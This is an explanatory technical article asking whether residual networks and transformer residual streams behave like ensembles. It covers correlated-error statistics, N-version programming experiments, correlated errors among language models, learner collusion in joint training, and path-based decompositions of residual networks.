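# Do residual networks inherit the robustness and failure correlations of classical ensembles?

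## Residual networks, ensembles and the question

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer, or small group of layers, adds its output to its input instead of passing on the output alone. Four researchers at Microsoft Research introduced the design in 2015 for recognising images, and it is now standard in large language models. An ensemble is a group of models whose separate answers to the same question are combined by averaging or voting. Researchers have compared the two since 2016 because a sum of many layers' outputs somewhat resembles the combined output of many small models. If the comparison holds, much of what statisticians know about ensembles would also apply to single residual networks, including the conditions under which ensembles fail.

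### Layers, residual blocks and depth

A neural network represents an input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to the right answer. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which measures how much the error would change with a small change in each weight. In a plain network the layers form a chain. With three layers the output is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), and the third layer receives only the output of the second.

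A residual block loosens this chain. For an input x it computes

y = x + f(x),

where f stands for the layer or layers inside the block. The route by which x passes around f unchanged is the skip connection. The block only has to supply a correction to x, and where x needs no correction, f can output something close to zero.

Residual networks were designed to fix an odd failure, in which adding layers made a network do worse on its own training data. This should not happen, since a deeper network could copy a shallower one and let the added layers pass their input through unchanged. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The deeper network's top prediction was wrong on 28.54% of the validation images, against 27.94% for the shallower one. Its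 training error was higher too, so overfitting could not be the reason. When the researchers inserted skip connections, which add no weights, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, below the 18-layer network's 27.88%. The same method let them train a 152-layer network on ImageNet and a 1,202-layer one on the smaller CIFAR-10 image set. However, the 1,202-layer network had a test error of 7.93%, worse than the 6.43% of their best 110-layer network, which they attributed to overfitting.

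It is clearer that skip connections help than why they do. The usual explanation is that they counter vanishing gradients. In a long chain of layers, the gradient is a product of many factors and can shrink almost to nothing before it reaches the early layers. He et al. doubted that this caused the trouble in their plain networks, because normalisation layers (which rescale the numbers between layers) kept the gradients at a reasonable size. They conjectured instead that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly.

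Three months later the same team put the weight on an unobstructed route for the signal. Applying the block formula three times, with x₀ as the input and x₁ and x₂ as the states after the first two blocks, gives

x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂).

The state at any depth is the input plus everything the blocks have added so far, so the gradient at an early block has two terms. One passes back through the weights of the later blocks, and the other comes directly from the end of the network with no weights in between. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, tested this by obstructing the skip connections of a 110-layer network that otherwise reached 6.61% error on CIFAR-10. When they halved the skipped signal in every block and left f alone, training failed. Halving both gave 12.35% error. Putting a small learned layer on the skip route gave 12.22%,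 even though that layer could have learned to pass its input through unchanged, so the network could represent a good solution that training did not find.

### The residual stream in transformers

The transformer, the architecture of today's language models, has the same structure. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each position separately. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) put a skip connection around each of these layers. Their original model's encoder had six pairs of these layers, and therefore twelve residual blocks.

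The name "residual stream" for the running sum comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, the stream is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, does its computation, and adds the resulting vector, called its write, back in. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. The stream itself does no processing. A write stays there unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention and MLP components do this.

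A residual network resembles an ensemble because its layers all add their outputs to one sum, from which the network computes its answer, much as an ensemble counts its members' votes. The first difficulty with the comparison is that each layer's input includes the outputs of earlier layers, whereas the members of an ensemble do not use each other's outputs.

How literally the residual stream is a sum depends on where normalisation is applied. The original transformer normalised after each addition, which rescaled the whole stream at every step. Modern models usually normalise only the input to each layer and leave the stream alone. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, known as pre-norm, as standard in modern language models. With pre-norm, the stream is a plain sum in which every write has a weight of one. It also grows with depth, so each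 layer's share of it shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. When a network performs well without one of its layers, that layer's small share may be part of the reason.

A few recent models depart from the plain sum. In late 2025, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote in *mHC* that the residual connection had kept its original form for a decade, and proposed widening the stream into several parallel streams, typically four, that are mixed at every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large language models built this way. The mixing matrices have no negative entries, and each of their rows and columns adds up to one. Mixing can therefore shift content between streams but cannot change the total, so the streams added together still form a running sum, now with a scaling factor on each write. Chen and colleagues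 go further and replace the fixed sum with learned weights over the outputs of earlier layers. Most techniques for studying the inside of a transformer assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026). Findings about ordinary transformers may therefore need retesting in these newer designs.

### What makes an ensemble

Suppose that five separately trained image classifiers receive the same photograph of a wolf. Together they form an ensemble, and each classifier is a member. Three output "wolf" and two output "husky", so a majority vote gives the correct label despite the two errors. The ensemble can instead average the probabilities that its members assign to each label, which takes account of how confident each member is.

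Residual networks have been used as members of ensembles. He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet competition by combining six residual networks of different depths. The ensemble missed the correct label in its top five guesses on 3.57% of the test images, while their best single network missed it on 4.49% of the validation images. An ensemble takes more computation than a single network, so a single network with the same benefits would be more efficient. In a comparison of translation systems by Vaswani and colleagues, using an ensemble raised one older system's English-to-German score by about 1.2 points of BLEU, which measures closeness to human translations, but took roughly eight times as much computation to train.

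Four properties of ensembles matter for the comparison, and the most basic is that members make partly different errors. If five classifiers choose between two labels and each independently mislabels 20% of images, their majority vote is wrong on only about 6%. Five identical copies would be wrong on 20%, the same as a single classifier. Real ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases.

An ensemble must also combine its members' outputs by averaging or voting. Each member produces a complete answer before the outputs are combined, so a system whose parts each contribute only a piece of one answer is not an ensemble.

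If we remove one of the five classifiers, the other four can still classify most photographs correctly. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, treat this as a key characteristic of ensembles: performance changes smoothly with the number of members, and each added member improves it less than the one before.

The remaining property, that members with a shared weakness fail together, is a liability. If the training photographs of wolves nearly all show snow, all five classifiers may come to treat snow as a sign of a wolf. A husky in a snowy garden then gets five votes for "wolf", and a user who takes agreement for reliability will trust the wrong answer more than if a single classifier had given it. Adding a sixth classifier trained on the same photographs would not help much.

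### Which properties carry over, and why

The comparison goes back to Veit and colleagues, who described a residual network as a collection of many paths from input to output. They noted that such networks are not strict ensembles and claimed only that they behave similarly. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived a formula in which greater depth corresponds to a larger implicit ensemble, but acknowledged that the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters.

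A residual network is one model, trained as a whole. The question is which of the four properties it has and, equally important, what causes each one. Much of this work began when Veit and colleagues removed single blocks from a trained 110-layer network and found that, in most cases, its error did not noticeably change. One explanation is that the other blocks held the same information, as the remaining members of an ensemble would. But the missing block may simply have contributed very little. He and colleagues had already found that individual layers tend to change the signal less as residual networks get deeper. Later blocks may also have compensated for the missing one. Each explanation would account for the nearly unchanged accuracy, but they lead to different predictions. If removing a block has little effect because the block did almost nothing, that gives no reason to expect that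 the network's blocks make independent errors or that an attacker would find the network hard to fool.

Joint training is the main reason to doubt that the ensemble properties come automatically. Each of the five classifiers learned to name the animal by itself. Ordinary training of a residual network scores only the final output, so no single block has to produce a usable answer. A block might write half of an answer that a later block completes, or correct something written earlier. The blocks also run in sequence. An early mistake goes into the sum from which every later block takes its input, so errors can spread through the network in a way they can't among separate classifiers. But a later block can also learn to correct the mistake, which no member of an ordinary ensemble can do for another.

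The answer matters in practice because redundancy would help a network keep working when part of it is damaged or when a developer removes layers to save computation, but it would also make unwanted capabilities harder to remove. Elhage and colleagues point out that creators and users of large models routinely discover capabilities they had not known about, some of them harmful, even years after training. Suppose a developer finds that a language model can give instructions for making a poison, traces the knowledge to one layer, and disables that layer's contribution. If other layers supply the same knowledge, the model can still give the instructions. The developer may not notice, particularly if they test the model with the same prompts they used to find the layer.

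An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to see. Adversarial examples test for weaknesses shared by the parts of a network, because a network with many parts is no safer than one with few if a single change misleads every part at once.

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component of a trained network to see what changes, as in the deletion of blocks from the 110-layer network. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer, which are the numbers the layer produces for each input. If the probe can tell wolves from huskies, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it. Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge or a capability. This requires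 more than refusal, because a model that refuses to describe the poison may still contain everything needed to describe it.

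## How averaging reduces error and how shared errors limit it

Averaging several estimates reduces error because some are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The benefit depends on the number of estimates and on how strongly their errors are correlated. Statisticians worked out this relationship well before residual networks existed, and anyone who treats a network's layers as an ensemble assumes that it also holds for layers.

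### The variance of an average

Suppose the M members of an ensemble each estimate the same quantity. Each member is right on average, but its errors have variance s, which is their mean squared size. The errors of any two members have correlation r, and at r = 1 all members make the same error every time.

To find the variance of the average, add s for each of the M members and r·s for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different members, then divide by M²:

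variance of the average = (M·s + M(M − 1)·r·s) / M² = r·s + (1 − r)·s/M.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The first, r·s, stays the same however large M becomes.

The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would reduce the variance as much as the actual correlated ones. Setting s divided by this number equal to the expression above gives

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)·r).

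The 110-layer network from which Veit and colleagues deleted blocks had M = 54 residual blocks. If an ensemble had 54 members whose errors had a correlation r of only 0.1, it would be equivalent to 54/6.3, or about 8.6, independent members. Doubling the ensemble to 108 members would raise this to just 9.2, and no number of members could raise it above 1/r, which is 10 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes the same 1/r limit in an analysis of language models that judge other models' answers.

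| Error correlation r | Effective number for 54 members | Ceiling for any number of members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | none |
| 0.01 | 35.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

In decision analysis, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the set's precision tend to be "remarkably low".

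The correlation can also be negative, though for M equally correlated members it cannot fall below −1/(M − 1). At that limit, which is −0.25 for five members, the average has no variance. Members whose errors offset one another could therefore in principle do better than independent ones. However, no value of the correlation reduces a bias that all members share. If every member overestimates by 3 on average, the ensemble does too.

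### Disagreement and the ensemble's error

The variance formula describes behaviour over many repetitions. For squared error there is also an exact relation that holds on every single input. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for ensembles that average their members' outputs:

ensemble error = average member error − diversity.

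Diversity, also called ambiguity, is the average squared distance between the members' outputs and the ensemble's output. Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with an average of 7. The ensemble predicts 11, and the members' squared distances from 11 are 9, 0 and 9, with an average of 6. Subtracting the diversity from the average error gives 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the ensemble's squared error of (11 − 10)² = 1.

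The relation follows from writing each member's error as its difference from the ensemble's output plus the ensemble's own error, squaring that sum, and averaging over the members. The cross terms vanish because differences from a mean average to zero. This step requires weights that add up to one, a condition that Krogh and Vedelsby called crucial. A residual stream adds each layer's contribution with a weight of one, and a single contribution is not a complete prediction, so the relation does not apply to it directly.

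Since diversity is never negative, an averaging ensemble can't have a larger squared error than its average member. It can still do worse than its best member, as happens in the example if we replace the prediction of 11 with 10. We can measure diversity without knowing the right answers. Strong disagreement means the average member error is large, but agreement doesn't guarantee that it is small, because the members may all be wrong in the same way.

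Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that ensemble members should disagree as much as possible, provided that their individual errors do not grow, but this condition is hard to meet. They trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples, and increased the disagreement by withholding a different set of examples from each network. Withholding 40 examples per network gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none, so the added disagreement roughly offset the increase in the networks' individual errors.

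### Majority votes

A classifier's vote is right or wrong, so errors do not cancel by size. A majority vote succeeds when fewer than half the members fail together. For the five independent classifiers described earlier, each with 20% error, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 5.8%.

Now suppose that all five members fail together on 10% of inputs and err independently on the rest. Each member's overall error stays at 20% if it is wrong on one in nine of the remaining inputs. The vote is then wrong on the whole shared 10% and on about 1.2% of the rest, for a total error of 11.0%. The members are as accurate as before, but the vote's error has nearly doubled. The correlation between two members' errors is now 0.44, and by the formula above the five are equivalent to 1.8 independent members. Adding more members would bring the error down towards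 10% but not below it.

Shared errors also make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence that the answer is right. With two labels to choose from, a unanimous vote is wrong about one time in a thousand when the members are independent, and about one time in six in the second case. An attacker who knows how to produce inputs from the shared 10% can fool all five members with one attempt.

Real shared failures are rarely so clear-cut. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a smoother case, in which each member errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and the members' scores are correlated. Here too, the error of the vote has a floor above zero, however many members are added. For members with 20% error, the formula gives a floor of about 0.4% when the correlation between hidden scores is 0.1, which preserves most of the benefit of voting.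 At a correlation of 0.5, the floor rises to about 12%, so more than half of the benefit is lost.

### Programs written independently

The usual way to get independent errors is to produce the members separately. Software engineers tried this in N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and a majority vote decides the output. By the 1980s the idea was influencing safety-critical systems such as the Airbus A310, which used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps. The case for the method rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

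Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

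Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Others had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher did not explain these faults.

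Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting removed the isolated failures. The remaining failures were shared, and most came from a recurring mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

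The gain was smaller on a wider range of tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

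### Why separate work still produces shared errors

An explanation was available before Knight and Leveson published their results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random and give both programs the same x. They fail together with probability θ(x)², since neither programmer influenced the other. Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², and

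average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. They therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, and the variance of the difficulty measures how far they depart from independence. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random for both coins together, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence.

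The difference is much larger when failures are rare. In one of their numerical examples, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures had been independent, a vote among five programs would have cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Because some inputs were harder than others, the vote cut it by a factor of about 100. On an input where most programs fail, voting increases the chance of failure. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote among five fails 68% of the time.

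The same argument applies to classifiers. A blurred photograph of a wolf is hard for all of them, even if they have different designs and training data. Because some inputs are harder than others, the errors of a network's layers would also be somewhat correlated, so a correlation would not by itself show that errors in one layer caused errors in another.

### Why more diversity is not always better

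Krogh and Vedelsby's relation covers only squared error and plain averaging. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to many other measures of error and combined it with the standard analysis of why single models go wrong:

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the error that no model could avoid. A member's bias is the part of its error that remains after averaging its predictions over many possible training sets, and its variance is how much those predictions change from one training set to another. Diversity is again the expected disagreement of the members with the ensemble. The relation requires a method of combining outputs that fits the measure of error. For squared error, the method is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, the usual measure for classifiers and language models, it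 is a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities. This is equivalent to averaging the members' scores before converting them into probabilities.

Diversity enters with a minus sign, but increasing it reduces the ensemble's expected error only if bias and variance stay fixed, which they rarely do. For unbiased members with equally correlated errors, diversity is (1 − r)(1 − 1/M)·s. Doubling each member's error variance, s, therefore doubles both the diversity and the ensemble's expected error.

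Wood and colleagues found a similar trade-off in trained networks. To recognise handwritten digits, they built some ensembles from networks with 20 hidden units and others from networks with 100. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the large ones made the better ensemble because each had less bias and variance. By contrast, adding more decision trees to an ensemble that predicted house prices left bias and variance constant, and all of the improvement came from diversity.

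Disagreement can make a majority vote less accurate even when the members' accuracy is held fixed. If two of three classifiers label a photograph of a wolf as a husky, their average error rate on that photograph is 67%, but the vote's error rate is 100%. Wood and colleagues proved that, under right-or-wrong scoring, no measure of disagreement that ignores the correct label can capture the effect of diversity.

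### Learner collusion

So far, the members have learned or worked separately. Most ensembles of neural networks are of this kind: each member minimises its own error, and the averaging comes afterwards. The alternative is joint training, which minimises the error of the average itself. If L is the measure of error, y the right answer and f₁ to f_M the members' outputs, the two objectives are

independent: (L(f₁, y) + … + L(f_M, y)) / M

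joint: L((f₁ + … + f_M) / M, y).

In practice, joint training does worse than independent training, even though it targets the error of the average, which is what counts in use. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet with eight network designs. Independent training was more accurate every time, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. Five small 18-layer residual networks reached 68.1% with independent training and 62.7% with joint training. For five networks of a compact design called SqueezeNet, the figures were 56.3% and 42.7%.

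The two objectives differ by exactly the diversity term, so joint training rewards disagreement. Jeffares and colleagues argue that the members can increase their diversity without learning anything different. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two members both predict 12. Their diversity is zero, and the squared error of their average, which is the joint objective, is 4. If one prediction moves to 112 and the other to −88, the diversity rises to 10,000, but the average is still 12 and the joint objective is still 4. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

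They looked for collusion in four tabular datasets by gradually moving the objective from fully independent to fully joint. Diversity stayed fairly low for most of the range, then rose sharply near the joint end, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Much of this diversity was spurious, since subtracting a constant from each member, chosen to leave the ensemble's output unchanged, typically removed about half of it. The members had also become dependent on one another. Leaving out a random few at test time seriously hurt performance near the joint end but had little effect elsewhere.

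A constant offset cancels on new inputs as well as on the training examples, so it does no harm while all the members are present. Offsets that vary with the input are riskier, because they may cancel on the training examples but not on others. In separate tests on two sets of small images, jointly trained ensembles had a clearly larger gap between their error on training data and their error on new data. Their apparent diversity had helped them fit the training data but did not carry over to new data.

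Training adjusts a residual network's layers jointly, so nothing directly penalizes a block for adding something that a later block must cancel. Some networks are trained with extra signals at intermediate layers, but each signal still trains all the blocks below it together. Large and varied block outputs are therefore poor evidence that the layers produce independent estimates.

The parallel with an ensemble is not exact, but if blocks depended on one another as heavily as the colluding, jointly trained members did, deleting one should usually cause serious damage. In Veit and colleagues' 110-layer network, it mostly did not. Either those blocks were not offsetting each other to that degree, or most of them contributed too little for deleting one to matter.

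### How independent separately trained language models are

Separate training avoids collusion, but it does not make errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the remaining dependence. They used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

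On the Hugging Face questions, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing more accurate members for an ensemble may therefore mean choosing members whose remaining errors are more alike.

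Two models with nothing in common might still agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Agreement on wrong answers also differs from the r of the variance formula, because it ignores how often two models are wrong on the same question. Kim and colleagues measured something closer to r in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions. They correlated the models' deviations from human ratings, and for two models of average accuracy from different companies the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overestimates r, because any mistake in a human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

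Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Answers were scored against the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.39. At that correlation, the nine models are worth 2.2 independent judges, and any number of similar models would be worth at most about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

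Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, that some cases are harder than others, accounted for only about 7% of the shortfall when Kohli measured the difficulty of sentence pairs by how much the 100 people disagreed. The pairs that are hard for language models evidently differ from those that people disagree about, and the models share much of this difficulty.

By these figures, the layers of a residual network could match a real ensemble without having independent errors. If their errors had a correlation of about 0.4, the layers would be as independent as Kohli's nine judges.

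## How a residual network divides into paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie compared a residual network with an ensemble whose members are paths rather than layers. A path is defined by whether it goes through or around each residual block.

### From three blocks to eight paths

The earlier formula for three blocks, x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂), still contains the intermediate states x₁ and x₂. Veit and colleagues replaced these one block at a time. Since x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀), the state after two blocks is

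x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)),

and the output is

x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) + f₃(x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))).

Each path to the output goes either through f₃ or around it, and the same is true of f₂ and f₁, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A binary code can label each path. For example, 101 goes through the first and third blocks and around the second. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, so the 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, has about 18 quadrillion.

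Veit and colleagues point out that plain networks also have many paths if we trace them through single neurons instead of whole layers. But those paths all have the same length, because each must cross every layer. In a residual network, the paths vary in length and use different subsets of the layers.

### Path lengths and the gradient

Of the eight paths through three blocks, one crosses no block, three cross one, three cross two and one crosses all three. In general, the number of paths that cross exactly k of n blocks is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), so path lengths have the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses. With 54 blocks the average path crosses 27, and more than 95% of paths cross between 19 and 35.

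Paths of medium length are therefore by far the most common, but they do not necessarily matter most in training. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along single paths of a trained 54-block network. They fed a batch of training images forward through the whole network. On the way back, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through f in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the others. They did this 1,000 times for each k. The size of the gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as k increased.

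They then multiplied the average gradient for each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths that cross 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Each block has two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep.

This band arises because longer paths are more numerous, up to a length of 27 blocks, but each carries less gradient. If every block passes on a fraction b of the gradient, the paths of length k contribute C(54, k)·bᵏ in total, which peaks when k is about b/(1 + b) of the network's depth. With b = 0.27, the peak is at 11.5 blocks and about 97% of the total comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, close to what Veit and colleagues measured. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) derived the same b/(1 + b) rule for a simplified network and proved that the contribution of paths far from the peak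 length becomes negligible as depth grows. They also argued that the dominant paths get longer during training because the scale of the blocks' outputs increases.

Multiplying a path's gradient by the number of paths assumes that the gradients point in roughly the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, N gradients would add up to only about √N times the size of one. With the same b, the peak would then move to paths of three or four blocks, so short paths would still dominate.

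As a check, Veit and colleagues retrained the network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training evidently does not need paths longer than 23 blocks. The blocks in use changed from batch to batch, so this does not show that a network with only 23 blocks would do as well.

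Splitting the gradient by path is mathematically sound. On the way back, a block multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives J, and the skip connection adds an unchanged copy. For two blocks this gives

(1 + J₂)(1 + J₁) = 1 + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁,

which is exactly one term per path. However, the values in J₂ depend on the input that the second block received, and that input already included the first block's output. Even the gradient that goes around the first block therefore depends on what the first block did.

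### Why paths are not separate members

The output does not split in the same way. For example, a network might have two blocks, f₁(x) = 2x and f₂(x) = max(0, x − 2). Given an input of 1, the first block adds 2, which brings the running sum to 3. The second block then adds max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, so the network outputs 4.

Now run the four paths separately:

| Path | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
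| Around both blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Through f₁ only | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Through f₂ only | max(0, 1 − 2) | 0 |
| Through f₁, then f₂ | max(0, 2 − 2) | 0 |

They add up to 3. The missing 1 appears only because f₂ received the sum of the original input and the first block's output. That sum is above f₂'s threshold of 2, though neither 1 nor 2 is on its own.

Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) raised this objection in *Wider or Deeper*, within months of the original paper. For a nonlinear block, f₂(a + b) generally differs from f₂(a) + f₂(b), so the nested terms cannot be split into 2ⁿ separate ones. The output of a two-block network is the sum of three terms, x₀, f₁(x₀) and f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)), rather than four. For n blocks, there are n + 1 terms rather than 2ⁿ. Wu and colleagues therefore described a residual network as an ensemble that grows linearly with depth. Even these terms are not separate models,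 since f₂ takes the first block's output as part of its input.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that the split into 2ⁿ paths is exact when every block is linear. If we replace f₂ with 3x, the network outputs 3 + 9 = 12, and the four paths give 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. But a network of linear blocks can only compute a linear function, so it would be a poor choice for recognising wolves.

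Adding or averaging the outputs of the smaller networks inside a trained residual network can fail badly to reproduce the full network's output. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 with 8 blocks and ResNet-34 with 16. Switching off the blocks in every possible combination produced 256 and 65,536 smaller networks. For ResNet-18, the average of their outputs had the same top category as the full network on only 0.6% of 10,000 images. For ResNet-34, no sum or average matched the full network's top category on more than 2.5% of images, and rescaling the result did not help.

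These smaller networks can combine several paths. With only f₁ switched on, for instance, the two-block example outputs 1 + 2 = 3, while the path through f₁ alone gives 2. But an ensemble averages whole models, so this directly tests whether the smaller networks could be its members. Both networks are much shallower than the one with 54 blocks, so switching off half their blocks may do more damage.

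An exact split assigns each set of blocks only the part of the output that no smaller subset of them produces. In the example, the input alone accounts for 1, the first block for 2, the second for 0 and the pair for the remaining 1. Yan and colleagues call these parts interaction coefficients, and by adding them up they recovered the output of both trained networks, up to rounding error.

### The Residual Expansion Theorem

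Dherin and Munn derived a formula for networks whose blocks make small changes. In their setup, an encoder turns the input into a vector z, n residual blocks process it, and a decoder multiplies the result by a matrix and adds a constant to produce a prediction. Block i computes z + λFᵢ(z), where the factor λ scales the change the block makes.

With two blocks, the second receives z + λF₁(z). If λ is small, this differs little from z, and a derivative can approximate the effect of the difference:

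F₂(z + λF₁(z)) ≈ F₂(z) + λF₂′(z)F₁(z).

F₂′(z) is a matrix that tells how much the second block's output changes when its input moves slightly away from z. Repeating this step for n blocks gives the Residual Expansion Theorem:

output of the blocks = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher.

The first sum runs over all blocks and the second over all pairs in which block i comes before block j.

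The zero-order term, z, goes straight to the decoder and gives the prediction of a network with no blocks. If the encoder is also just a matrix and a constant, this base model is linear. The first-order term is a sum of n one-block networks, each of which applies its block directly to z. The second-order term has one entry for each pair of blocks, or 1,431 entries for 54 blocks. Each entry estimates how much block i's output changes what block j adds, unlike a path, which applies block j to block i's output.

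For large n, there are about nᵏ/k! terms at order k. With λ = 1, the output can therefore grow very fast with depth, which Dherin and Munn regard as the basic reason why deep residual networks have needed normalisation layers. With λ = 1/n, the first-order term becomes

(F₁(z) + F₂(z) + … + Fₙ(z)) / n,

a plain average that does not grow as we add blocks. The second-order term has n(n − 1)/2 entries divided by n², so it comes to about half an average. At order k the factor is about 1/k!.

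### Which scaling factor works

Dherin and Munn tested the scaling on CIFAR-10. The table shows test accuracy. The networks with 1,000 blocks had half the width of the others because of memory limits.

| Scaling factor | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 1, without normalisation | 85.2% | training failed | training failed |
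| 1/n, without normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| 1/√n, without normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Scaling by 1/n, which turns the sum into an average, makes deep networks trainable without normalisation. The larger factor 1/√n doesn't produce an average, but it gave better results, especially at 1,000 blocks. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too strongly, since 1/k! is already 1/120 at order five.

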